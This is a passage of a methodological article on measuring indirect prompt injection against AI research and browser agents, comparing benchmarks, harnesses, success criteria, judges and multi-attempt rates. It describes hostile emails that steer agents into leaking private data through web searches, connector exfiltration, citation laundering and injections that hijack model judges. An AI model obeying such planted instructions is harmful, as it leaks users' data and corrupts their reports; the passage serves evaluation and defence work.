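Rashidi also varied the maximum number of turns and found practically no effect. With limits of three, five and seven turns, the rates for the first position were 60%, 60% and 65%, and those for the second and third positions did not change. Most runs had ended before the limit mattered, so this result doesn't apply to research agents that may retrieve material hundreds of times. The paper's suggestion that developers could stop most of these attacks by cleaning only the first tool result doesn't apply to them either, since the hostile email may be the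 thirtieth that a research agent reads.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they started one of their browser agents at different points. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent began at the shop's homepage and in 97.2% when it began at the review containing the injected text. They inspected the runs and found that agents starting from the homepage often seemed to fail before reaching the review. If the agent was equally easy to persuade from either starting point, it reached the review in about 73% of the runs that began at the homepage. A more competent agent would reach it more often, so the attack success rate could rise even if the agent were no easier to persuade.

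Some tests remove the first factor. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan collected 85 runs of coding and personal agents and replayed each on the new model from the point of injection. The resulting rate measures what the model does after it encounters hostile text, so it can't be compared directly with a rate from complete tasks.

Large collections of complete tasks don't easily separate the two factors either. *INFUSE* (2026) covered 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs, and found that attack success was associated with the length of the run and the kind of environment the agent worked in. It leaves the causes to controlled experiments, which is sensible because long tasks differ from short ones in many other ways.

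### Similar goals and consistent surroundings

StakeBench also varied how closely the attacker's goal resembled the user's. The user wanted to buy one product, and the injected review tried to make the agent buy another. When both products were in the same category, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs with one agent and 79% with the other. When they were in different categories, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. When the attacker's goal involved no purchase, the rates were 6% and 28%, though that change may also have made the goal harder to carry out. Rashidi noticed something similar in the five tasks where no attack worked, most of which had goals far removed from what the user wanted.

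A tester can get a low attack success rate by choosing goals unrelated to the agent's task. For example, if the agent is writing a report on new employees, looking up an employee's address is close to the task, while deleting old invoices is not. A fair test would include both kinds of goal and report their success rates separately.

The last condition was whether the surrounding content agreed with the hostile text. Wang and colleagues paired the same negative review with either a matching star rating or a contradictory one. With GPT-5, the contradiction cut attack success from 56% to 19%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 86% in both cases. Whoever writes the review also chooses the star rating, so a contradictory rating offers no real protection.

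StakeBench tests browser agents that can buy things and change orders, so its percentages do not apply to a research agent that only reads and searches. The rating experiment still suggests that a hostile email in a test mailbox should be consistent with its own sender field and the messages around it. Otherwise, the agent may reject the email because of a contradiction that a real attacker could have removed.

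## What is tested: the model, the agent or the product

Two testers can plant the same email in the same mailbox, make the same request and still report very different success rates, because one tested a language model and the other a finished product.

A model takes in text and produces text, some of which may be a request to use a tool, but it cannot read a mailbox on its own. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "agent harness" for everything around the model that makes it an agent, beginning with the loop that calls the model, carries out the requested action and feeds back the result. A product such as deep research in ChatGPT adds protections, including filters that look for attacks, checks on outgoing links and requests for the user's confirmation.

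### One email, three results

The hostile email tells the agent to put an address from the mailbox into a web search. To test the model, a tester can save the context just after the agent opens the email and record what the model writes next. If it writes a search containing the address, the attack has succeeded, even though no search takes place. To test the agent, the tester lets the harness carry out the search. The attack now fails if, for example, the harness gives the agent no web access while it reads private mail. In a test of the product, the attack succeeds only if the search also gets past any checks between the agent and the web.

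OpenAI designed its check of this kind, Safe Url, to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to continue. In deep research, the check covers both searches and visits to web pages. An email can therefore trick the model into trying to send data every time without the product ever sending it.

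OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the check treats web addresses, which can carry private data to whoever runs the site. An independent crawler builds an index of public addresses without seeing any user's conversations or accounts. If the exact address the agent wants to open is in that index, it probably contains nothing private, and the agent can load it automatically. If not, the agent must try another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI decided against simply trusting well-known sites, partly because those sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere. The post covers only addresses, not how the check judges a search query, which is often new text even when harmless.

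A confirmation prompt leaves the decision to the user, who may approve the leak. OpenAI acknowledges that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings. Some warnings also have little to do with the risk. For example, when a website asks OpenAI not to catalogue its pages, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to that site, according to OpenAI's help page on generated links. A product test therefore needs a rule for what the user does. Counting every warning as a successful defence assumes that the user always refuses. OpenAI's posts on Safe Url give no figures for how often it catches a leak or how often users approve one anyway.

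Safe Url would not stop the other hostile email, which falsely announces a new onboarding policy, because no private data leaves the mailbox. OpenAI also says that the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy. An attack on the report's conclusions would probably succeed about as often against the product as against the agent, unless some other filter caught it. How much a model test overstates the danger to users therefore depends a lot on the attacker's goal.

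### How much the harness matters

The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites a test of 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12% (six tasks) with one harness and 2% (one task) with another. That test measured ability, but harnesses also affect security.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents on software projects with hostile setup instructions. It ran the same model on identical files in two harnesses, Claude Code and Copilot CLI. Claude Code did better on one attack because it pauses before running a command, which gives the model a chance to act on warning signs it has noticed. Copilot CLI did better on another because its built-in instructions emphasize security, which led the model to flag an untrusted web domain. Without the pause, Claude Opus still refused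 in about a third of runs, so the harness strengthened caution the model already had.

Two broader tests also found that the harness had a large effect. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same models and tasks on three open-source harnesses, and scores shifted by up to 15 points out of 100. No harness was best overall. The score combines safe outcomes, recognition of the attack and usefulness, so it isn't an attack success rate. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) attributes the robustness of most of the agents it tested mainly to harness design.

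Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) made the comparison closest to deep research in *Agent-Fence*. They put one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, into eight agent designs, two of them research agents. They turned 91 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources, into research tasks lasting many turns, and introduced 14 classes of attack gradually during the conversation. They counted a run as a security break if the agent used a tool without permission or unsafely, accepted orders from someone with no authority to give them, let the attack corrupt its memory or goals, or gave a wrong answer that they could trace to the attack.

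| Agent design | Mean security break rate |
|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 51% |
| CrewAI | 48% |
| BabyAGI | 45% |
| OpenDevin | 42% |
| Deep-Researcher | 39% |
| Open-Researcher | 36% |
| LlamaIndex | 34% |
| LangGraph | 29% |

These figures are averages that include attacks that run up the user's bill, which succeeded most often, at 62%, so they are not injection rates. Direct and indirect prompt injection each averaged below 20% across the eight designs. Puppala and colleagues classed a design as exposed to indirect injection if the attack succeeded in at least 30% of runs. Four designs met that threshold, including both research agents.

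Puppala and colleagues also disabled parts of two agents to see what caused the security failures. Removing persistent memory reduced failures from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%. Designs with more tools and more permitted retries tended to do worse.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. It classes all eight designs as exposed to direct injection, which should put the average at 30% or more, but it reports an average below 20%. Each design's overall rate leaves out attacks that don't apply to it, so the designs faced somewhat different mixes of attacks. The model is also old and fairly small by now. The study is decent evidence that design matters when the model stays the same, but only weak evidence for how the eight designs rank, and Puppala and colleagues don't claim to rank particular implementations.

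### Connectors in one session

The connectors switched on during a run are also part of what is being tested. In 2025, Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, built a connector for ChatGPT that met OpenAI's requirements and logged everything the agent sent to it. He switched on this connector and one for Linear, a service for tracking software work, then asked deep research to list open issues. One of the connected sources contained hostile text, and the agent sent sensitive information from Linear to his server. In one query it combined the name of a live service with login details from several tickets.

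Rehberger concluded that all the tools in a research session share one trust boundary, a line that data should not cross without a check. He found no such line between connectors.

One result was accidental. An old ticket in his Linear account still contained an injection he had written to test a different agent, and deep research appeared to start looking for a way to carry it out.

This demonstration gives no success rate, and Rehberger noted that the product might have changed in the two months before he published. It still matters for interpreting test results, because a tester who connects only the mailbox learns little about the risk to a user who has also connected a service run by a stranger. OpenAI's description of Safe Url mentions searches and page visits in deep research but not queries from one connected source to another, so a product test should include those queries.

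### What OpenAI's system cards cover

OpenAI's published injection tests have changed considerably since deep research launched in February 2025. At launch, the agent read the web and files the user uploaded, and OpenAI's tests did not involve connected accounts. OpenAI's launch system card reports five kinds of attack, all meant to alter the final answer, for example by making it include a set phrase or an advertisement. On text, the attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 4.0% of samples before safety training and in one of 985 afterwards. On material that included images, they succeeded in 5% to 19% of samples before the training and in one of 181 afterwards.

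OpenAI had also barred the agent from making up web addresses, so that it could not hide private data in one. The published tests compare a model before and after training. None of the attacks tried to steal data, so this restriction would not have blocked them, and the tests don't measure how well it worked.

ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. It combined deep research with a browser agent and could read connected accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says attackers might steal data from connectors, but the injection tests it reports used web pages. With a text browser, the model resisted 99.5% of attacks. With a visual browser, it resisted 95% of irrelevant instructions, 78% of attempts to steal data already in its context and 67% of attempts to steal data it first had to fetch.

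OpenAI states that these figures cover only the model's behaviour, not its full set of protections, which also included monitors, filters, confirmations and limits on network access. For any set of attacks, the two are related by

P(attack succeeds against the product) = P(model obeys) × P(protections miss it, given that the model obeys)

For the hardest attacks, P(model obeys) was 33%. The card doesn't report the other factor, so the product's failure rate on those attacks could have been anything from 0% to 33%.

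The card reports that the agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that called for it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before at least 99.9% of financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to permissions. OpenAI doesn't describe this test as including attacks. The agent was trained to confirm actions that change something in the world, such as a purchase or a sent email, and a web search that contains a private address doesn't obviously count as such an action.

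The most relevant recent results concern dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. A dot works with connected tools and responds to new emails on its own initiative. It isn't a deep-research agent, and it can do more damage because it can act as well as read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model behind dots and has an appendix on injection through email. An automated attacker that knew the dot's task, tools and rules for asking permission wrote emails with realistic senders.

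In the bulk version of the test, each of 100 runs delivered 500 simulated emails, about a third of them hostile. OpenAI recorded no successful attack among the 16,600 hostile emails. In the runs that its staff inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back from risky actions and told or asked the user. However, so many attacks in one mailbox might make an agent more cautious than usual. The other version avoids this problem. The attacker revised a single email in response to what the dot did, and each draft went to a dot that had not seen the earlier ones. None of 2,638 attempts succeeded.

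Human testers, who often posed as colleagues or legitimate services, did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and in when dots asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, which mitigated the problems in the selected scenarios it retested. It accepts that some vulnerabilities remain, and reports that exploiting them typically took considerable preparation, plus either a very permissive request from the user or advanced techniques across several channels. The card doesn't say how many attempts the human testers made, so the zeros cover only one automated attacker, and people with more varied methods got further.

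It is also unclear how much of the product the email tests included. OpenAI says that some tests in the appendix leave out the production safeguards and others examine particular protections, but it doesn't say which kind the email tests were. In the same card, the jailbreak tests ran without production safeguards, while the Gray Swan injection score comes from a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint".

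### What a confirmation rule adds

The card for GPT-6 Astra isolates the effect of one protection, a confirmation policy, which is text that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI ran its models with and without this policy on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The comparison shows how much one layer can change a result, although these were not injection tests.

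| Unintended outcomes | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, exfiltration of data | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all kinds | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, exfiltration of data | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy more than halved the overall rate for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so testing that model without the policy would have greatly overstated how often users met these problems. The policy barely changed the overall rate for the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which did no better on exfiltration with it.

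The harness also made little difference to GPT-6 Astra. On a harder version of the office tasks, OpenAI found similarly low rates of severe misbehaviour in dots and in Codex, its coding agent, even though the two used different confirmation policies. When a model rarely fails, the rest of the system may have little left to fix. The large differences in *Agent-Fence* came from a much weaker model.

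### Choosing what to test

The best argument for testing the model alone is that it allows a clean comparison of models. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model keeps no memory between calls, so everything that determines its next output is in the context it receives. An attacker who can write part of that context can therefore influence the output. The tester can give the model the altered context and score from 0 to 1 how close its output comes to what the attacker wanted, without building the rest of the agent.

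Bazinska and colleagues froze ten such situations, each with three levels of defence, and collected 194,331 different attacks from players of an online game. They built a benchmark from the attacks and compared 34 models on it. Models that reasoned before answering were more secure, but larger models were not. Every model received the same text at the same point, which is hard to arrange with complete agents. In Rashidi's experiment with office tasks, for example, one model's 0% attack success rate included nine runs in which it never received the injection.

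Model tests are also useful because protections around a model can fail or be absent. A company that builds its own mail agent on an OpenAI model doesn't necessarily get ChatGPT's link check. Even a developer's own safeguards may not stop a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, showing that attackers broke through an agent operating a graphical interface within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models do much better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. But the Opus 4.6 figures better show what the safeguards contributed, because Anthropic published results with and without them.

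A model test is limited because nobody connects a mailbox to a bare model. Bazinska and colleagues accept that the rest of the agent plays a crucial role in security, for instance by restricting what the agent may do at each step. They also note that a call to a commercial model may pass through the provider's own filters, so an outsider trying to test the model may be testing part of a product. A ranking of models may also not hold for products, since changing the harness reversed the result of an attack on coding agents.

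An outside tester of a product usually can't switch off its protections, so when an attack fails they can't tell whether the model refused, a filter caught the email or the link check stopped the search. If the developer later loosens the link check, the old result no longer applies, and the tester may not know that anything changed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims state the versions of the model and harness, the permissions and the exact trust boundary, which would at least let readers notice such changes.

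The product result matters most to someone deciding whether to connect their mailbox, provided the test used the same connectors and a realistic user. Someone choosing a model to build on will find the model result more useful. A developer can get both results from one set of runs by recording whether the model wrote the search containing the address, whether the harness tried to send the search, and whether the search reached the web.

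## What counts as a successful attack

Several things have to happen between a hostile email's arrival in a mailbox and any harm to the user, and testers disagree about which of them makes the attack a success. Suppose again that the email tells the agent to look up an address in the mailbox and put it into a web search. The possible outcomes, in order, are:

1. The agent retrieves the email, for example in a list of search results.
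2. It reads the email, so the full text enters the model's context.
3. It mentions the email in its reasoning or its report.
4. It starts to follow the instruction by looking up the address.
5. It completes the attacker's goal by sending a web search that contains the address.
6. Harm results, because someone who shouldn't have the address gets it and uses it.

Most testers count an attack as successful when the agent completes the attacker's goal, though some count it as soon as the agent starts working toward that goal. Harm rarely appears in the results because the test accounts contain invented data.

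An agent may mention the email to warn the user about it, so a mention alone does not show that the attack succeeded. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a study of attacks on reasoning agents, therefore recorded both whether the agent completed the malicious task and whether its final answer alerted the user. In most scenarios of the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final response. In most other tests, an attack that made the agent leak the address would count as a success even if the agent then told the user.

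Whether an outcome counts as a successful attack can also depend on who wrote the text. In an example from *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has fallen for an injection if an unrelated email gets it to change the amount on a supplier's bill, but not if it pays a bill that the supplier inflated, because a supplier may decide what its own bill says.

### One experiment, four rates

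In a hypothetical experiment with 200 runs, the agent reads the hostile email in 160, begins to comply in 40 and completes the attacker's goal in 10.

| What counts as success | Share of all 200 runs | Share of the 160 runs that read the email |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning to comply (40 runs) | 20% | 25% |
| Completing the goal (10 runs) | 5% | 6.25% |

All four rates are correct. The 5% is closest to what a user wants to know, because it includes the runs in which the agent happened to miss the email. The 25% is more useful to a developer who wants to know how easily the text diverts the model. (Dividing the 10 completed runs by the 40 that began also gives 25%, but this measures how often a diverted agent manages to finish, which may be mostly a matter of competence.)

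Published rates can differ just as much depending on the denominator. Participants in the competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded in 8,648. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by judged attempts would give 12.8%. Neither rate is ideal, because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it. They probably submitted the promising ones, and nobody judged the rest.

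A paper can also misstate the denominator when it cites another paper's result. The WARP study's abstract gives a range for only the runs in which the search returned the altered page, but the survey by Luo and colleagues repeats it as a share of reports.

### AgentDojo

Much of today's scoring comes from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's goals across four simulated environments: an office workspace, a chat service, a bank and a travel agency. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gives 629 cases. Each task and goal has a short program that inspects the simulated accounts after the run and returns yes or no.

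They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it solves the user's task without adversarial side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent meets the attacker's goal.

The attack rate does not count partial successes. One goal in the travel environment required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal data. Attacks with this goal succeeded in 0% of cases, although the agent often did one of the two.

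AgentDojo is still widely used, and *MetaPI* calls it the most popular benchmark for indirect injection. Recent defence papers such as *Heads of Security* (2026) report its measures, and the usual set of test cases has grown to 949. Its original attacks are now weak against strong models, so papers such as *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) keep its tasks and scoring but supply new attacks.

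The scoring programs also have faults. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found cases in which the injected text overwrote information the user's task depended on, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could have solved the task. One program required a recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, and failed an agent that sent the right message plus an extra one. Repairing such cases raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%, with no change to the agent.

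A deep-research agent with read-only access cannot change the mailbox, so inspecting the accounts after the run will not show whether an attack succeeded. The tester has to check the log of outgoing queries and the agent's report instead.

### WASP

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested browser agents on working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker could post on these sites but not change their layout or other people's posts. The test combined each of 21 attacker goals with two user tasks and two ways of delivering the injection, for a total of 84 cases.

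The study used two measures of attack success. For the intermediate rate, a GPT-4o judge read the agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task. For the end-to-end rate, a fixed rule checked whether the site's final state matched the attacker's goal. The table shows four of the agents. Two of them received web pages labelled as tool output, which OpenAI had trained the models to give lower priority than the user's request.

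| Agent | Diverted (intermediate) | Attacker's goal completed (end-to-end) | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, pages labelled as tool output | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| o1, pages labelled as tool output | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

The second agent has a perfect end-to-end score, but the attack diverted it in more than half the cases and it finished less than a third of the users' tasks. Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that diverted agents often got lost, for instance by clicking on something irrelevant. They call this "security through incompetence". These are old models, and their low end-to-end attack success rate is no evidence that a more capable successor would resist the attack.

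WASP results are hard to compare because papers report attack success differently. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports both rates, while *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion as a successful attack, to err on the side of caution. A reader can't tell from "attack success on WASP" alone which measure was used.

WASP has also become easier to pass. *ceLLMate* (2025) notes that WASP's fixed attacks rarely succeed end to end. Its own test therefore assumed that the attacker had already taken over the agent, and used scripts to carry out the attacker's goals directly. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can finish one of WASP's user tasks, posting a preset comment on an issue, without reading the description that contains the injection. It changes the task so that the agent must read the description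 to know what to post.

### Ways of judging success

Text in an email cannot manipulate a check of the final state, but the person who writes the check's rule can make mistakes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a serious one in Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the attacker's tool, but the benchmark itself added that tool to the agent's selection. When they let the agent choose its own tools, GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%.

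Fixed rules also miss a secret that the agent has paraphrased. *MetaPI* therefore uses fixed rules where it can and has a model judge leaks in free text.

A planted marker is a word or string that should appear only if the attack worked. *Meta-SecAlign* uses a "witness word" that a model will almost certainly produce if it follows the injection and almost never otherwise. For the hostile email, a tester could invent an address that exists nowhere else and look for it in the queries. Where the marker appears also matters. Rashidi counted an attack as successful only if the target string appeared in a tool call, so an agent that only repeated it in its answer, perhaps as a warning, did not fail. Like any exact match, a marker misses paraphrases.

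Human judges can handle paraphrases and half-finished attacks, but they are slow. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* required people to read the transcripts of all 1,200 runs. Judges also seem to agree more easily on what an agent did than on whether the case was an injection at all. In *PISmith* (2026), two annotators agreed on all 200 outcomes they labelled. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, two annotators reviewed 111 draft cases and agreed only 84.7% of the time on whether the user's request determined the decision that the attack targeted.

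A model is the cheapest judge of free text, but it has to read the text it is judging, and an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge too. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided model judges for this reason. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on model judges that succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. *Beyond Instruction Override* reduces this risk by giving the judge only the relevant field, such as the body of a sent email, instead of the whole run. Its automatic scores, which combine this judge with fixed rules, matched human annotators in 97.2% of judgments.

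Model judges also make ordinary mistakes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a model that said it could not reveal a password and then revealed it. The judge relied on the stated refusal and recorded the attack as failed. A search for the password would have caught the error.

Model judges may overcount successful attacks more often than they undercount them. In *SynChain* (2026), a model judge disagreed with human reviewers on 4 of 100 runs, and in *PISmith* on 4 of 200. In all eight cases, the judge recorded a success and the humans did not. *SynChain* reports no statistical evidence of a systematic difference (p = 0.125), but with four disagreements, its test cannot produce a smaller p-value.

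Agreement of 96% or 98% is enough when attacks often succeed, but it can make the measured success rate badly wrong when they rarely do. Suppose an attack truly succeeds in 10 of 1,000 runs and the judge wrongly counts 2% of the failed attacks as successes. It will record about 30 successes, of which 20 are false, and report a rate of 3% instead of 1%. When successes are rare, a person can easily correct this by reading every recorded one. They should also read a sample of the recorded failures, because any successes the judge missed, such as the leaked password, will be among them.

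### Conclusions, citations and queries

When an attack on a research agent targets the report, there may be no single action to check. The studies of misleading content scored a corrupted conclusion in several ways, such as whether the report named the attacker's product as its top pick or endorsed a false conclusion. Pan and colleagues also measured intermediate steps, including the share of retrieved documents that contained false content and the shares of the agent's sub-questions and working notes that followed the attacker's claims. They call the last two attack success rates, although they are calculated over sub-questions and notes rather than runs.

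A report can also make a false claim look credible by citing its source correctly, which Luo and colleagues call citation laundering. Checking the sentence against the cited page won't catch this, because the planted page does support it. The tester has to check whether the report relies on the planted source, and should keep a copy of what the agent received, since a website can show people a different page. Runs without an attack are necessary here too, because citations can fall short even with no attacker involved. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences produced by AI search engines.

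Private facts can also leak through search queries without any instructions from an attacker. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 1,001 tasks, each a chain of short questions in which later questions depend on earlier answers. A second model acts as an observer, such as a search provider, that sees only the agent's web queries, in order.

In one example, an agent searches twice for a company's online traffic growth in 2020. It then finds the figure, 15%, in a private document and uses it in a search about something else. No single query reveals that the company's online traffic grew 15%, but an observer who sees all three can infer it.

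Gurung and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leak. The observer may guess what the agent is researching, answer a private question it is given, or state a private fact unprompted. Their headline rate is the share of runs in which at least one of the observer's answers or unprompted claims was fully or partly right.

By this measure, a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, leaked in 34.0% of runs. Training it only to do the tasks better raised the share of chains it solved from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised leakage to 51.8%. When training also penalised leaks, the model solved 58.1% of chains and leaked in 6.5% of runs. This privacy-trained model leaked less than the original but sent more web queries, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much they reveal.

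The absolute leak rates depend heavily on the judge. On the same 100 tasks, the original model leaked in 38.3% of runs when one model acted as observer and judge, and in 52.0% when a stronger model did. Both ranked the three versions of the agent the same way. Gurung and colleagues did not check the leakage labels against human judgment. Their observer also sees every query in a task, which makes this a stress test.

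A private fact in a query doesn't prove that the hostile email caused the leak, so the tester should also run the same request without the email and report both rates. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes such a baseline. In a paper-review task, one model met the attacker's goal 3% of the time with no injection.

### Why utility belongs beside resistance

An agent that refuses every request never leaks an address, so its attack success rate is 0%. Some defences come close to this. Bhagwatkar and colleagues added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks for agents that use tools. Without a defence, GPT-4o solved 51.7% of the tasks when there was no attack, and 56.1% of attacks succeeded. A detector for injected instructions cut attack success to 0% but also cut the share of tasks solved to 6.9%. A second defence, which removes only the suspicious text from tool results, also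 reached 0%, but the agent still solved 59.1% of the tasks.

The same trade-off appears with newer models. On AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues found that a detector reduced attack success against DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to 0.0%, but also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* compared two defences that both held attack success at zero on one benchmark. The agent completed 86.2% of its tasks with one defence and 18.5% with the other.

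Utility needs as careful a definition as attack success. Agent Security Bench checks only whether the agent called the expected tools, so some models got a perfect score by calling every available tool. A measure can also be too strict if it requires an exact form of answer that no user would care about. For the report on new employees, a reasonable measure would be how many of the genuine onboarding messages the agent found and reported correctly.

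Testers should measure whether the agent produces the report the user asked for, both without the hostile email (benign utility) and with it (utility under attack). If a defence stops the whole run whenever it detects an injection, a stranger can block the user's report by sending an email that contains one. Attack success would be 0% and benign utility would look fine, so the problem would show up only in utility under attack.

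Separate averages for task completion and attack success don't show how often both happen in the same run. If an agent completes 80% of reports and leaks the address in 20% of runs, the leaks may all occur in runs with no report, or they may all occur in runs with a report that looks good. The second case is worse for the user, who has no reason to suspect a leak. AgentDojo's definition of utility under attack excludes runs with adversarial side effects, whereas *Beyond Instruction Override* scores the user's task and the attack independently. With independent scores, a tester can publish a small table of how many runs fall into each of the four combinations, without any extra runs.

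## Attack success rate and the number of attempts

An attacker can send more than one hostile email, so developers often publish attack success rates for 10, 15 or 200 attempts as well as for one. The rates for the same model on the same test can differ more than tenfold depending on the number of attempts.

### Attempts and scenarios

An attempt is one run of one attack in one scenario. A scenario is a combination of user task, environment, location of the injected text and attacker's goal. Suppose a tester makes 10 attempts in each of 20 scenarios, and 10 of the 200 attempts succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is 10/200, or 5%.

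The ASR per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If ten of 200 attempts succeed across 20 scenarios, the ASR per attempt is 5%. The ASR per scenario is also 5% if all ten successes came from one scenario, but 50% if each came from a different one. An agent with one serious weakness can therefore have the same per-attempt rate as an agent with ten small ones.

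A per-scenario rate means little without the number of attempts, because extra attempts can only raise it. The ASR at *k* attempts, or ASR@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds in a scenario. Testers usually average it across scenarios. If a tester has made *n* attempts in a scenario and *c* of them succeeded, the estimate for any *k* up to *n* is

ASR@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

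where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that include a success. For example, one success in 20 attempts gives an ASR@10 of 50%, since half of all groups of ten include the successful attempt.

### When a single-attempt rate predicts the rest

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So

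ASR@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Repeated runs of one email against one request and one version of a product nearly meet these conditions. The email that OpenAI described worked 50% of the time, so it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two runs and a 97% chance in five.

The formula fails for a set of scenarios when attacks are much more likely to succeed in some than in others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in one scenario and no chance in another, for an average of 5%. With *p* = 5%, the formula predicts an ASR of 99.4% at 100 attempts. But at least one attempt will almost certainly succeed in the first scenario and none will in the second, so the average ASR is about 50%.

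To get the right answer, the tester has to apply the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* to each scenario's own chance of success per attempt and then average the results. This average can never exceed the result of applying the formula to the average chance, because the formula rises more and more slowly as *p* grows (a case of Jensen's inequality). The same is true when the attacks differ in quality, since a badly written email that has failed once will probably keep failing.

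The ceiling assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. An attacker who rewrites the email after each attempt can exceed it.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as a worked example

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show clearly how the formula fails, although Anthropic released the model in November 2025 and the results don't indicate how current models would perform. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the success rates of attacks against it on a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, for three different numbers of attempts.

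| Attempts | Reported ASR | Formula with *p* = 4.7% | Value of *p* that would give the reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 1.0% |

The formula's prediction is only a few percentage points too high at ten attempts, but far too high at 100. If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of succeeding in every scenario, all 100 attempts would have failed in fewer than 1% of scenarios. They all failed in 37% of scenarios.

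A simple split reproduces all three figures. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, the ASR is 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at 100.

Other splits fit equally well. If each attempt has a 7.9% chance of success in 59% of scenarios and a 0.1% chance in the other 41%, the three rates are 4.7%, 33.5% and 62.9%. At 1,000 attempts, the ASR would still be 63% under the first split but about 85% under this one. The published averages are not enough to tell which split is closer to the truth, so we can't reliably predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts from them. Even separate results for each scenario might not be enough, because a scenario with a 0.1% chance would withstand 100 attempts about nine times out of ten.

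Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. With that value of *p*, the formula predicts practically 100% at 200 attempts, well above the 78.6% that Anthropic measured. In a constrained coding environment, the model had an ASR of 0% at 200 attempts.

### GPT-6 Astra's two results

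OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra contains two results for indirect injection that seem hard to reconcile. On OpenAI's internal test, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, averaged per query. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's public competitions, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% at 15 attempts per scenario.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded per query, OpenAI's test | Formula's ceiling at 15 attempts on that test | ASR at 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks |
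|---|---|---|---|
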